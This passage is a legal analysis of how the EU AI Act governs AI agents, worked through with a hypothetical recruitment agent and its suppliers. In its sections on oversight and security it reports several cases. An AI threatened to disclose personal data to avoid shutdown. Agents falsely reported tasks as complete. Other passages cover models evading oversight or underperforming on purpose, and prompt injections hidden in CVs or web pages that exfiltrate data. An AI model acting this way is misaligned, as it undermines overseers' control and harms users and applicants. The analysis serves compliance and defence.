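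Article 13 is more specific, requiring V's instructions to state how accurate the agent is and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, the instructions must also explain how well the agent works for particular groups of people and what input data it needs.

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of its AI systems, AI models, tools, services, components or processes to specify "by written agreement" the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, summarises this as a duty on suppliers to provide the information. The article's wording is slightly weaker, because it obliges both companies to write down what the supplier will provide,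 and the contract then obliges the supplier to provide it. The provider still cannot agree to go without information it needs for compliance, because the agreement must cover what the provider needs to meet its legal duties.

### How far one known failure travels

Suppose S's tests show that its agent overlooks jobs listed in the side column of a two-column CV. The agent then ranks applicants who list jobs there as less experienced than they are.

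The cause may be M's model. If M knows that the model confuses the order of text in columns, M has to tell S, because this is a limitation of the model. But M may never have tested the model on CVs, and Article 53(1)(b) does not require it to find out how the model handles every customer's documents.

S must describe the failure in the instructions it writes for deployers of its agent. V is probably not a deployer when it builds the agent into its own product, so it cannot safely rely on Article 13. In practice V will usually receive the instructions with the product, but Article 25(4) gives it a firmer claim to the information. V needs that information to manage the risk and write its own instructions, so a contract that covers only price and server uptime would not be enough.

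S might also discover the failure six months after signing. Unlike Article 53(1)(b), Article 25(4) does not expressly require updates. But V has to manage risks throughout the product's life, and it cannot do so "fully" if S keeps later discoveries to itself. V would be wise to have the contract require S to report new failures.

V must then warn E, which could have a recruiter read two-column CVs or ask all applicants to use a simple form. If V does not warn E, E has no claim against S under Article 25(4), because that article helps only the provider of the high-risk system.

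The duty to pass on information about the failure stops at E. E must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and under Article 86 a rejected applicant can ask what role the system played in the decision. Neither rule requires E to disclose that the agent misreads two-column CVs, although an applicant who knew this could send a CV with a different layout.

Applicants may still be able to find the information themselves in S's instructions for use, since Annex VIII requires providers of most Annex III systems to upload these to the public part of an EU database. But an applicant would first have to know that V's product contains S's agent, which nobody has to disclose.

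Information also has to travel back up the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers usually have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers know more about how people use the product. If E notices the failure first, its monitoring duties require it to inform V where relevant. The Act has no general rule requiring V to then tell S, or S to tell M, so they have to agree on this in their contracts.

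### When the failure is in a tool

The failure may instead come from a tool that is not an AI system. Suppose V's orchestrator sends every CV to C, a company whose software converts PDFs into plain text by fixed rules. C knows the converter drops side columns. S's agent ranks the remaining text correctly, but the result is just as unfair to the applicant.

C is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so Articles 53 and 13 do not apply to it. Of these provisions, only Article 25(4) applies to C. The same is true of T, which runs the calendar, and of many companies that operate MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. It provides a short description of each tool, which the agent's model uses to choose among them. A description usually covers what the tool does and what input it needs, but may omit known failures.

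Article 25(4) covers tools and services that a high-risk system uses, as well as those integrated into it. C could object that the article was not written for services like its own, because Recital 88, as Hartnett quotes it, refers to suppliers that help with training, retraining, testing, integration into software and "other aspects of model development". A converter that an agent calls during normal operation is not obviously on that list, but a recital cannot narrow the clear words of an article. The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend would show V which suppliers it needs agreements with.

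Trade secrets are only a limited objection to disclosure. Article 25(5) protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, which may be a drafting mistake, since paragraph 3 requires no disclosure. Recital 88 in any case allows suppliers to protect their trade secrets, so C could keep its source code confidential. Telling V that the converter drops side columns, however, would reveal little.

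The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by the same fines as breaches of Article 25(2). The new rule applies to "providers and operators". Article 3(8) defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, and C is none of these.

Arguably, "operators" must include suppliers here. Providers are already operators, and Article 25(4) gives duties only to providers and suppliers, so the extra word would otherwise add very little. Still, courts are reluctant to stretch a defined term to impose a penalty. If there is no agreement, V probably bears the risk of a fine alone, even if C refused to sign.

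The rule also applies only if V's product is high-risk. If a customer-service agent that was not high-risk used the same converter to read complaints, C would have no duty under Article 25(4) to explain what the converter misses.

### Free and open-source components

Article 25(4) does not apply to suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components, other than GPAI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes a free converter could hardly negotiate with every company that downloads it. The Act instead encourages such developers to publish documentation such as model cards and data sheets, according to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page.

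If V uses the volunteer's converter, V may therefore not learn about the known failure. V remains responsible for its product and has to test the converter itself. Unlike a customer of C, V can inspect the code and run as many tests as it likes.

But if a company hosts the free converter as a paid service, as it might with an open-source MCP server, it probably needs an agreement with V. Under recital 103, AI components that a supplier sells or otherwise monetises should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. A simple converter may not be an AI component, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

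S might also publish its ranking agent as open-source software. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's general exception for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones, so S would still owe deployers instructions under Article 13 if it places the agent on the market or puts it into service. It is less clear whether S needs an agreement with V, because the exemption in Article 25(4) mentions components but not AI systems, and a subagent can be both.

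Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source GPAI models from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b), unless the model has systemic risk. Oddly, the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) expressly excludes GPAI models. The Omnibus added models to its list of things a supplier provides. Before that, a provider could have argued that Article 25(4) did not cover models at all, because the earlier wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, did not list them.

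Read literally, the Act does not require a company that publishes an open-source GPAI model to give documentation under Article 53(1)(b) to a provider that builds on the model. But as soon as the provider builds the model into a high-risk agent, the Act requires a written agreement between the two, even though the company may not know that the provider exists. A licence accompanied by good documentation might count as the agreement, but the Act does not settle this.

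### The many-hands argument

The "many-hands problem" that Gardhouse and colleagues see in agent chains predates AI agents. Among other works, they cite Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article on accountability in computing.

One analysis argues that the Act recognises the division of labour by giving each role its own duties, but assumes that companies further down the chain can manage risks using what their suppliers tell them. This fails if the information is too late or too general. It can also fail if a company has good information but no technical means to monitor or stop the agent. According to the analysis, the problem is hardest with tool suppliers, which strongly affect what an agent can do but are neither model providers nor system providers. Contracts fill some of this gap, but the analysis considers them unlikely to produce enough information and technical cooperation.

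The argument is weakest on responsibility, because V is responsible for the whole product it sells, including the effects of C's converter. If the missing column harms an applicant, someone in the chain still has legal duties. The argument is stronger on control, because C can change the converter overnight and V may notice only when the rankings change. An agreement could require C to announce updates or keep an old version available, but Article 25(4) does not specifically require either.

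If C knows about the failure, an agreement can bring that knowledge to V. But Nugteren points out that providers cannot document behaviour that arises only when their product interacts with systems they do not control. For example, a better converter might move the side column to the end of the text, while S's agent reads only the first two pages. C has lost no text and S has documented its page limit, yet the agent still misses the applicant's jobs. V can discover this only by testing the two together. In this case, "technical access" in Article 25(4) matters more than the duty to share information, because it allows V to demand a test environment.

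Article 25(4) therefore contradicts the claim that the Act ignores tool suppliers, but it gives them little reason to cooperate. If C has thousands of customers outside the high-risk class, it loses little by refusing V's terms. V can then look for another converter or build its own.

### When an agent picks a tool at runtime

A contract is hardest to arrange when nobody knows in advance which tool the agent will use. V's orchestrator might search a public directory of MCP servers, find a converter that V has never heard of and send it an applicant's CV a second later.

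The converter is a tool "used" in a high-risk system, so Article 25(4) appears to require an agreement. The article does not say when the companies must conclude it, but V cannot manage a risk in time if it learns of the risk after the ranking. On a strict reading, V may therefore let its agent call only open-source tools and tools whose suppliers have already signed. This would remove much of the benefit of an open directory, but V also has another good reason to limit the tools: it must test and document how the agent may change.

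The strict reading is unreasonable in some cases. If the agent opens a university's website to check whether a degree exists, the university arguably provides a service that the agent uses, but V could not reasonably be expected to sign an agreement with every university in Europe. It would be more sensible to require agreements for services that do part of the system's work, such as converting or ranking CVs, and not for sources that the agent only reads. The Act does not make this distinction, so V cannot be certain that an authority would accept it.

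V could also let the orchestrator accept a supplier's standard terms automatically. The Act does not define "written agreement", and electronic terms may be enough. But if the terms only exclude the supplier's liability, V would not learn from them what the converter gets wrong. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that the Commission might ask legal experts to draft model terms for contracts that AI concludes automatically. These would be separate from the model terms under Article 25(4), but they could help with the same problem.

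Nugteren suggests that outside bodies could certify an agent's properties, such as its level of autonomy, the tools it can reach and how it handles data. Other companies could then check the certificate before letting their own agents interact with that agent. V's orchestrator, for example, could refuse to call any agent without one. These checks would be fast enough to keep up with agents, but a certificate for S's agent might list all its tools and still omit the problem with two-column CVs. Nugteren says the technology is at an early stage and wants pilot projects before binding standards.

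A more conventional solution would be for the directory's operator to collect information from each tool supplier and sign a single agreement with V. V could then hold one company to its promises, though the operator could pass on only what the suppliers disclosed.

### Model contract terms

Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to develop voluntary model terms for contracts between high-risk system providers and their suppliers. The Office must consider the needs of particular sectors and publish the terms free of charge. The article sets no deadline, and the Office appears not to have published any terms by early October 2026.

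The Omnibus also left a gap in this power. It added AI models to the list of supplies that need an agreement, but the sentence on model contract terms still lists only tools, services, components and processes. That sentence would clearly cover terms for V and C, but would cover terms for V and S only if S's agent counts as a component.

The Commission has already produced model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. According to Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, it first published them in September 2023 and has since updated them for the Act, and private companies can use them too. They cover the purchase of a finished system, so they would be more useful to E in its contract with V than to V in its contract with C.

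These clauses also show that a general template can achieve little. Sanchez-Graells criticises the updated version in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* because its article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity had hardly changed apart from a new reference to the Act. If the terms for tool suppliers only repeated the phrase "necessary information", C could sign them without mentioning side columns.

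Nugteren's recommendations are more specific. She wants providers to document the communication protocols an agent uses, the limits on its actions, and its behaviour when it competes or cooperates with other agents. She also wants the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to write templates for deployers that cover agent identification, coordination safeguards, and logs. She adds that deployers cannot specify or check such behaviour unless providers have to document it.

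For tools, the most useful terms would probably require the supplier to list known failures, describe the inputs it has tested, give notice of updates and provide access to a test version. C could refuse voluntary terms, but they would still help a small company like V show what the law expects, and C would find it harder to dismiss the request as unusual.

### Pooling information in a central body

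Contracts pass information between two companies, but some patterns are visible only across many products. If ten recruitment agents use C's converter and each vendor notices a few strange rankings, each may attribute them to chance. Each vendor has to analyse its own system's interactions, but Nugteren observes that vendors have no mechanism for sharing their findings.

Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office or another central body pool important information that companies already supply under the Act. They call this "a useful starting point" for agents that interact. That body could notice that all ten vendors have the same problem and look for a common cause.

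To find it, the body would have to know that all ten use C's converter. Annex IV requires a provider's technical documentation to cover how the system interacts with outside software and, where relevant, third-party tools used in development. But providers normally keep this documentation and give it to authorities on request, and the agreements under Article 25(4) also stay with the companies. A central body that pooled only what authorities already hold could therefore miss the connection, so it would need at least a list of the main tools in each high-risk agent.

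The body would also need a way to warn the vendors. Article 78 requires authorities to keep business information confidential, which could prevent them from passing on a supplier's documents. A short warning that the converter drops side columns would reveal much less and would reach vendors whose contracts with C never mentioned the problem.

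## Whether agents can meet the duties on oversight, accuracy, security and transparency

Even with good information from its suppliers, the vendor of a high-risk agent still has a legal duty to build a product that people can oversee, that works accurately and that resists attack. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents fit these duties badly, while Nannini and colleagues treat most of the difficulties as engineering problems. As before, V sells the recruitment agent, E hires staff with it, S supplies the ranking subagent and M supplies the language model.

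### Human oversight

Article 14 requires V to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. V must build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for E to implement, or both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the person overseeing the agent must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. That person must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the agent in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

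Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this works for agents. A switch that shuts an agent down after certain events is useful only if the developer can specify those events in advance, but agents often meet situations that nobody foresaw. An agent may also take an action that cannot be undone by returning it to an earlier safe state. If V's agent has wrongly sent 300 rejection emails, stopping it does not recall them. Several agents working together may also act faster than any person can follow.

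This criticism overstates what Article 14 requires. The article requires a way to halt the agent, not a way to undo everything it has done, and mentions reversing an output only as one option alongside disregarding or overriding it. It also gives the stop button to a person, who can react to events the developer did not list.

Involving a person before an agent takes an irreversible action protects better than reviewing the action afterwards. Nannini and colleagues argue that later review is not enough if the action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case, the agent needs confirmation prompts, an undo function where technically possible, and limits on its autonomy that the deployer can adjust. V's agent could reserve a meeting room on its own but wait for a recruiter's approval before rejecting a candidate.

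A recruiter who has to approve 300 emails may approve them without reading them carefully. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent. To reduce interruptions, Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the unapproved action. The agent could keep reading new CVs while the rejections await approval. This saves time, but it does not ensure that the recruiter reads the rejections carefully.

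An agent might also evade oversight. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model can learn evasion from training texts that describe it, or from reinforcement learning that happened to reward it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, working in a simulated company, read internal emails saying that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Because the scenario was artificial, the experiment is evidence that such behaviour can occur, but it doesn't measure how often.

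In another study that Nannini and colleagues cite, Shapira and colleagues found that some agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying system showed otherwise. V's stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to its tools, not just tell the model to stop. The recruiter's screen should show the mail server's records as well as the agent's own report.

### Whether deployers must implement the oversight measures

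Gardhouse and colleagues claim that providers must specify oversight measures but that deployers need not implement them. In their view, deployers' general duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly cover complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as requiring deployers only to observe the system passively and to suspend its use when risks arise.

The Act contradicts this claim. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use a high-risk system in line with its instructions, and Article 13(3)(d) requires those instructions to include the oversight measures. If V's instructions tell E to have a recruiter approve every rejection, E breaches Article 26(1) when it lets the agent send rejections alone. Article 26(3) leaves E free to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human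 oversight measures indicated by the provider", but E must still implement those measures.

Gardhouse and colleagues quote Article 26(1) when they discuss misuse but do not apply it to oversight. A narrower version of their criticism is still sound, because E's duty is only as precise as V's instructions. If V writes only that E should "ensure suitable supervision", E has a lot of freedom, and V may prefer vague wording because demanding instructions make a product harder to sell. Article 26(2) requires E to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not limit how many applications one recruiter may oversee.

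### Accuracy and robustness

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that many agent tasks have no single correct answer. In their example, an agent allocating limited housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. If nobody can say which household should have received help, nobody can count the agent's mistakes. The consistency requirement does not solve this problem, because developers usually measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

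A city that uses such an agent can still measure much of the agent's work by checking whether it read each household's income correctly, applied the legal conditions and followed the published priorities. The city can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. Article 15 leaves room for such tests because it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and does not prescribe a metric.

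No test can determine whether a year on the waiting list should count for more than having a third child. The city has to make that choice before the agent starts work. If the agent chooses the weights itself, there is no standard to measure its accuracy against. The objection is therefore a good reason not to delegate that choice, but it does not prove that an agent cannot comply with Article 15.

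Agents can also be good at one part of a job and poor at another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment from 2025 in which Claude ran a small office shop for Anthropic. It found suitable products but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Models have improved since, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often today's agents fail. It shows, though, that good results in one workplace may not carry over to another.

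Robustness, which Article 15(4) describes as resilience to errors and faults, addresses this problem more directly. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it the best suited of the Act's performance requirements because it also covers interaction with people and other systems. They cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins at consumers' expense. They object that the Act concentrates on backup systems, fail-safe plans and biased feedback loops, and largely leaves out agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways. But Article 15(4) gives backups and similar solutions only as examples of how robustness "may be achieved", and the general duty of resilience is broader.

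Article 9 adds a duty to manage risks throughout the system's life. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it therefore misses harm nobody foresaw. This is mainly a problem the first time such harm occurs, because Article 9(2)(c) requires providers to evaluate further risks that appear in post-release monitoring data.

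Nannini and colleagues raise a more technical difficulty. If an agent can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps, the number of possible sequences is up to

k<sup>n</sup>

Twelve tools and eight steps allow about 430 million sequences, too many to test individually. The Act does not require V to test them all, and V can reduce the number by having the software block the tools a task does not need. If each task needs only four tools, 65,536 sequences remain. V could then test the riskiest ones and a sample of the others.

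### Cybersecurity and limits outside the model

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists several kinds of attack, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this list a poor fit for agents, because an attacker may combine actions that each look harmless into a harmful plan.

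The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how hidden text on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect and send out a user's credentials and code. An applicant could similarly use white text in a CV to instruct V's agent to rank the CV first and email the other applicants' files to an outside address. The Act's list of attacks includes inputs designed to cause a mistake, which covers prompt injection. Because the list is not exhaustive, the general security duty would apply even if prompt injection did not fit that category.

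Nannini and colleagues, who cite the same requirement as Article 15(4), argue that V cannot meet it by writing "never forward CVs" in the system prompt. The model receives both this instruction and the CV as text, and may follow either. V therefore has to enforce the limit in software that the model cannot change. In their example, an agent that summarises emails has permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. An injected command to delete the inbox then fails even if the model follows it.

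The same approach requires several further controls:

- The agent cannot do anything that the person using it has no right to do.
- It receives login credentials only for the action it is about to perform.
- Its permissions shrink when it reads material from an untrusted source.
- Its logs distinguish actions the user requested from actions the AI started.

Article 15(5) requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks but does not prescribe any of these techniques, so the argument is an inference from the rule's purpose. The inference is strong for a recruitment agent, because V would struggle to justify a safeguard that an applicant can bypass with a sentence in a CV.

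External limits do not stop every attack, because an attacker can misuse the permissions V's agent needs to read CVs and send emails. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a survey by Kim and colleagues which found that current defences do not prevent harm through permitted actions. V could reduce the risk by allowing emails only to the address in each applicant's file and by blocking attachments.

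In February 2026 guidance described by Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority advises that an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people unless a human oversees it. V's agent combines all three, so a person should approve its important actions.

Some vendors may be able to rely on the Cyber Resilience Act to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. But Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act also requires the vendor's declaration of conformity to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 demands, which would be difficult for a vendor that has secured its product against ordinary hacking but not against prompt injection. Nannini and colleagues therefore overstate the point when they write that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act "substitutes" for compliance with the cybersecurity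 part of Article 15.

### Data that an agent collects while it works

Article 10 requires the provider to manage the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The provider must know where the data came from, record the original purpose of any personal data and look for harmful bias. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this assumes a fixed collection of data that a company can inspect before release. An agent keeps gathering data after release and may carry it from one context to another. For example, a personal assistant that knows a user's medical history and finances should give a clinic only the medical history.

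But most of the data an agent gathers at work is not training data. A new CV is input data, and Article 26(4) requires E to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. The GDPR also limits what E may do with the CV. If V later uses the CV to retrain the ranking model, it becomes training data and Article 10 applies. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to define when stored interactions stop being operational records and become training data.

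Memory falls between these categories, because it can change an agent's behaviour without any training. The Spanish authority's guidance partly fills this gap by calling for separate memories for different users and purposes, strict retention periods and a way to delete personal data. V could follow this guidance by giving each vacancy its own memory and deleting it when the job is filled.

Tests for bias can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Omnibus moved the permission to use such data for this purpose into a new Article 4a. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the rule is designed for a company that uses the data briefly, corrects the bias and deletes the data, but an agent needs repeated checks. V can still delete the data after each check if it has a lawful source of data for the next one, but repeated checks cost more than a single check.

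It is less clear how far Article 10 applies to M's model. Under Article 10(6), a developer that trains no model has to apply these rules only to its test data. V could argue that this provision covers it if it uses M's model unchanged. Gardhouse and colleagues favour a broader reading that also covers the personal data used to train the model, partly because deployers may need to know where that data came from for their own data protection assessments. That reading protects people better, but V may be unable to get this information from M.

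### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

The duty covers creditworthiness and insurance, but it also applies to public bodies, and to private companies providing public services, for almost every use in Annex III. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it too narrowly when they write that it mainly covers creditworthiness and insurance. A city must carry out the assessment if it allocates housing aid with an agent or hires staff with V's product. E does not have to do so when it hires with the same product, although the agent can harm applicants in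 the same way.

Gardhouse and colleagues rightly criticise this gap for private employers. They also list private education among the uses left out, but under recital 96 private bodies can provide public services in education, so some private schools may have to carry out an assessment.

E has other duties that cover some of the same issues. It will probably need to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires it to use V's instructions in that assessment. The assessment need not examine every effect on fundamental rights, and E would not routinely have to send it to the authority.

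Gardhouse and colleagues also object that the assessment is done once or periodically, while an agent may keep changing. Article 27(2) requires the deployer to update the information when it considers that any element has changed. The city must therefore reassess its housing agent if it learns that the agent now favours smaller families, but it may never learn this if it does not monitor the results.

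### When an agent must identify itself

Article 50 applies to agents in every risk class, and most of its duties took effect on 2 August 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties took effect. Breaches of Article 50 carry the same maximum fines as breaches of Article 25(2).

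According to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the guidelines require an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If the provider cannot reliably predict whether the agent will interact with people, the agent must identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to do so. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is the word "assistant" or an invisible digital mark. National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that people must receive the information by the first interaction.

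The duty also protects people who never chose to use the agent. In the Commission's May draft, it applied whether the agent communicated with the person who instructed it or with a third party, according to National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026). If a private user's assistant telephones a restaurant, it must tell the employee who answers that it is an AI system. The company that sells the assistant is responsible for meeting this duty.

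The requirement to name the person behind the agent is useful to that employee, but it goes beyond the text of Article 50(1), which requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could challenge this part of the guidelines in court.

Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction with natural persons, so exchanges between machines fall outside it. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft described direct interaction as typically happening in real time or nearly so, and excluded cases in which someone merely receives an AI system's output.

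| Situation | Must the agent identify itself under Article 50(1)? |
|---|---|
| An applicant chats with the agent on E's website | Yes, unless its artificial nature is obvious |
| The agent emails an applicant and answers the replies itself | Probably, although email is not always close to real time |
| A recruiter edits and sends an email that the agent drafted | Probably not, because the applicant only receives the output |
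| V's orchestrator sends a CV to S's ranking agent | No, because no person takes part |
| The agent writes to an inbox that an applicant or the applicant's AI assistant may answer | Yes, because contact with a person is reasonably likely |

The exclusion for machines applies only to Article 50(1). Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, and its wording does not require a person to be present. Systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as an example of exempt editing.

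Nannini and colleagues interpret the transparency duty more broadly than the guidelines do. They argue that it covers everyone whose rights or interests an agent affects, such as a person whose account it changes through another company's software. They are right that notifying all these people would be difficult, but Article 50(1) does not require notice when the agent never interacts with the person directly, though other laws may.

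Article 50(3) also requires deployers to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent may contain these functions among many others, and that a deployer may struggle to explain when they operate. Two of their examples, a tutor and a workplace monitor, face a stricter rule if they infer emotions, because Article 5 largely prohibits emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

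### The twelve-step compliance sequence

Nannini and colleagues combine these duties into a sequence for providers, numbered from 0 to 11. Some steps can run in parallel.

| Step | Task | What an agent provider has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Check whether the product is an AI system | Whether an orchestrator with three subagents is one system or four |
| 1 | Identify the GPAI model and its provider | Which model limitations matter, and whether fine-tuning creates new duties |
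| 2 | Classify the system | Whether to exclude high-risk uses or design for them |
| 3 | Set up quality management | How to cover the agent's behaviour after release |
| 4 | Set up risk management | Which actions need a person's confirmation |
| 5 | Manage data and bias | When stored interactions become training data |
| 6 | Design logs, transparency and oversight | How far the deployer can adjust the agent's autonomy |
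| 7 | Secure the system against AI-specific attacks | How to enforce permissions outside the model |
| 8 | Check the Cyber Resilience Act | Whether the agent is software that the law covers |
| 9 | Map other EU laws | Which laws each tool and external action triggers |
| 10 | Carry out the conformity assessment | Whether an outside body must take part |
| 11 | Monitor the system after release | When a change in behaviour requires a new assessment |

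The sequence works well for V, whose product is clearly high-risk. Most Annex III systems need only an internal assessment at step 10, so providers like V usually decide for themselves which oversight measures are suitable, without an outside body checking that choice before the product goes on sale.

The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend appears in full only at step 9. V needs much of that information earlier, for classification at step 2 and risk management at step 4, so it should begin the inventory at the start.

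Article 50 has no step of its own, even though many agents trigger duties under that article and none under Chapter III. The provider of a customer-service agent that is not high-risk could skip most of steps 3 to 7 and overlook the disclosure duty. A step for Article 50 should be added immediately after classification.

### Impossible, costly and underspecified duties

Several analysts describe parts of compliance as impossible, but the Act does not require some of the tasks they describe, such as undoing every irreversible action or testing every sequence of tools. Nannini and colleagues also call transparency "structurally undeliverable" if an attacker can imitate an agent, because people then cannot know which system they are dealing with. A provider must make its own agent identify itself and protect that agent against attack, but Article 50 does not make the provider responsible for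 every impostor.

They also claim that widely used agent software, such as LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen, does not produce the records Article 12 demands. In their view, the logs must explain why the agent chose one tool or plan over another. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, so a full explanation may be unattainable. But Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically, which V can arrange. The claim of impossibility is strongest for high-risk agents with untraceable drift.

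Other duties are feasible but burdensome. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that close oversight can remove much of the benefit of an autonomous agent. Limiting permissions is manageable for an agent with three tools, but Nannini and colleagues found no ready-made product that could do it for a platform with hundreds. Providers must address such problems to the degree the Act requires, which includes identifying the risks, documenting the safeguards and detecting when these fail. Nannini and colleagues do not conclude that providers must solve every such problem before release.

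The remaining disputes are mostly about duties that the Act leaves vague. V can measure how often its agent misreads a CV, but Article 15 sets no maximum error rate, and Gardhouse and colleagues do not expect the technical standards to set one either. If V requires a recruiter to approve rejections, Article 14 does not specify how long the recruiter should spend on each. V may therefore try in good faith to comply and later learn that an authority expected more.

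## Duties of model providers, incident reports and supervision

Some of the problems V must solve in its recruitment agent begin in M's language model. If the model tends to evade oversight, every agent built on it may do the same. The safety duties in Chapter V of the AI Act apply only to models with systemic risk, so the examples below assume that M's model is one.

Under Article 55, M must evaluate the model, keep it secure, reduce its risks and report incidents. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers these duties. Article 55(2) reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, and under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore overstate the Code's effect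 when they write that following it creates this presumption.

### How the Code applies to agents

The chapter covers models, not AI systems, so V has no duties under it. It affects agents indirectly, because M must consider the software into which M can reasonably foresee others integrating the model.

M first identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory for every provider that follows the Code:

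- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, such as making it easier to build a weapon
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence**, meaning large and sophisticated attacks that the model makes possible
- **Harmful manipulation** of large populations or of people who take important decisions.

M must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Unfair rankings of job applicants could in theory be one, but the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A bias that M's model carried into thousands of recruitment products might spread widely enough, but M could argue that much weaker models have the same bias, so it isn't specific to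 advanced capabilities.

To find these risks, M works through a list of possible sources, many of which describe agents. The list includes the abilities to plan over long periods, use tools and evade human oversight, and tendencies to collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them. It also includes access to tools and interactions with other AI systems. Nugteren reads the Code as requiring providers to evaluate collusion and miscoordination. The Code is a little less strict. M considers these tendencies when it decides which risks its model poses, and has to test for them only where they matter to a risk it has identified.

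Measure 3.2 requires M to use state-of-the-art test methods and to include open-ended testing that can reveal unexpected behaviour. An appendix requires M to draw out the model's full capabilities, for instance by giving it scaffolding, tools and more computing power, and to reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The test conditions must match the products planned for the model. They must also match known uses of similar models, unless M can rule out a similar use of its own model. If M knows that vendors gave its previous model access to email, it should therefore give the new one email access in tests too, rather than only asking it single questions.

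The assessment continues after release. M must update its report to the AI Office when there are reasonable grounds to think that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include additional tools and new integrations into AI systems. If M itself plans a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If M also sells agents, it must monitor the model inside them.

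Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safeguards and gives eight examples. One covers techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. M may choose other safeguards, although Nugteren describes these techniques as required. But under Measure 4.2, M may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, so one of these techniques could become necessary if nothing else reduces the risk enough.

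### Risks that arise between agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati ask how model providers should deal with harm that arises only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful. They object that the Code acknowledges such risks but does not explain what mitigation they require or whether model providers are responsible for them.

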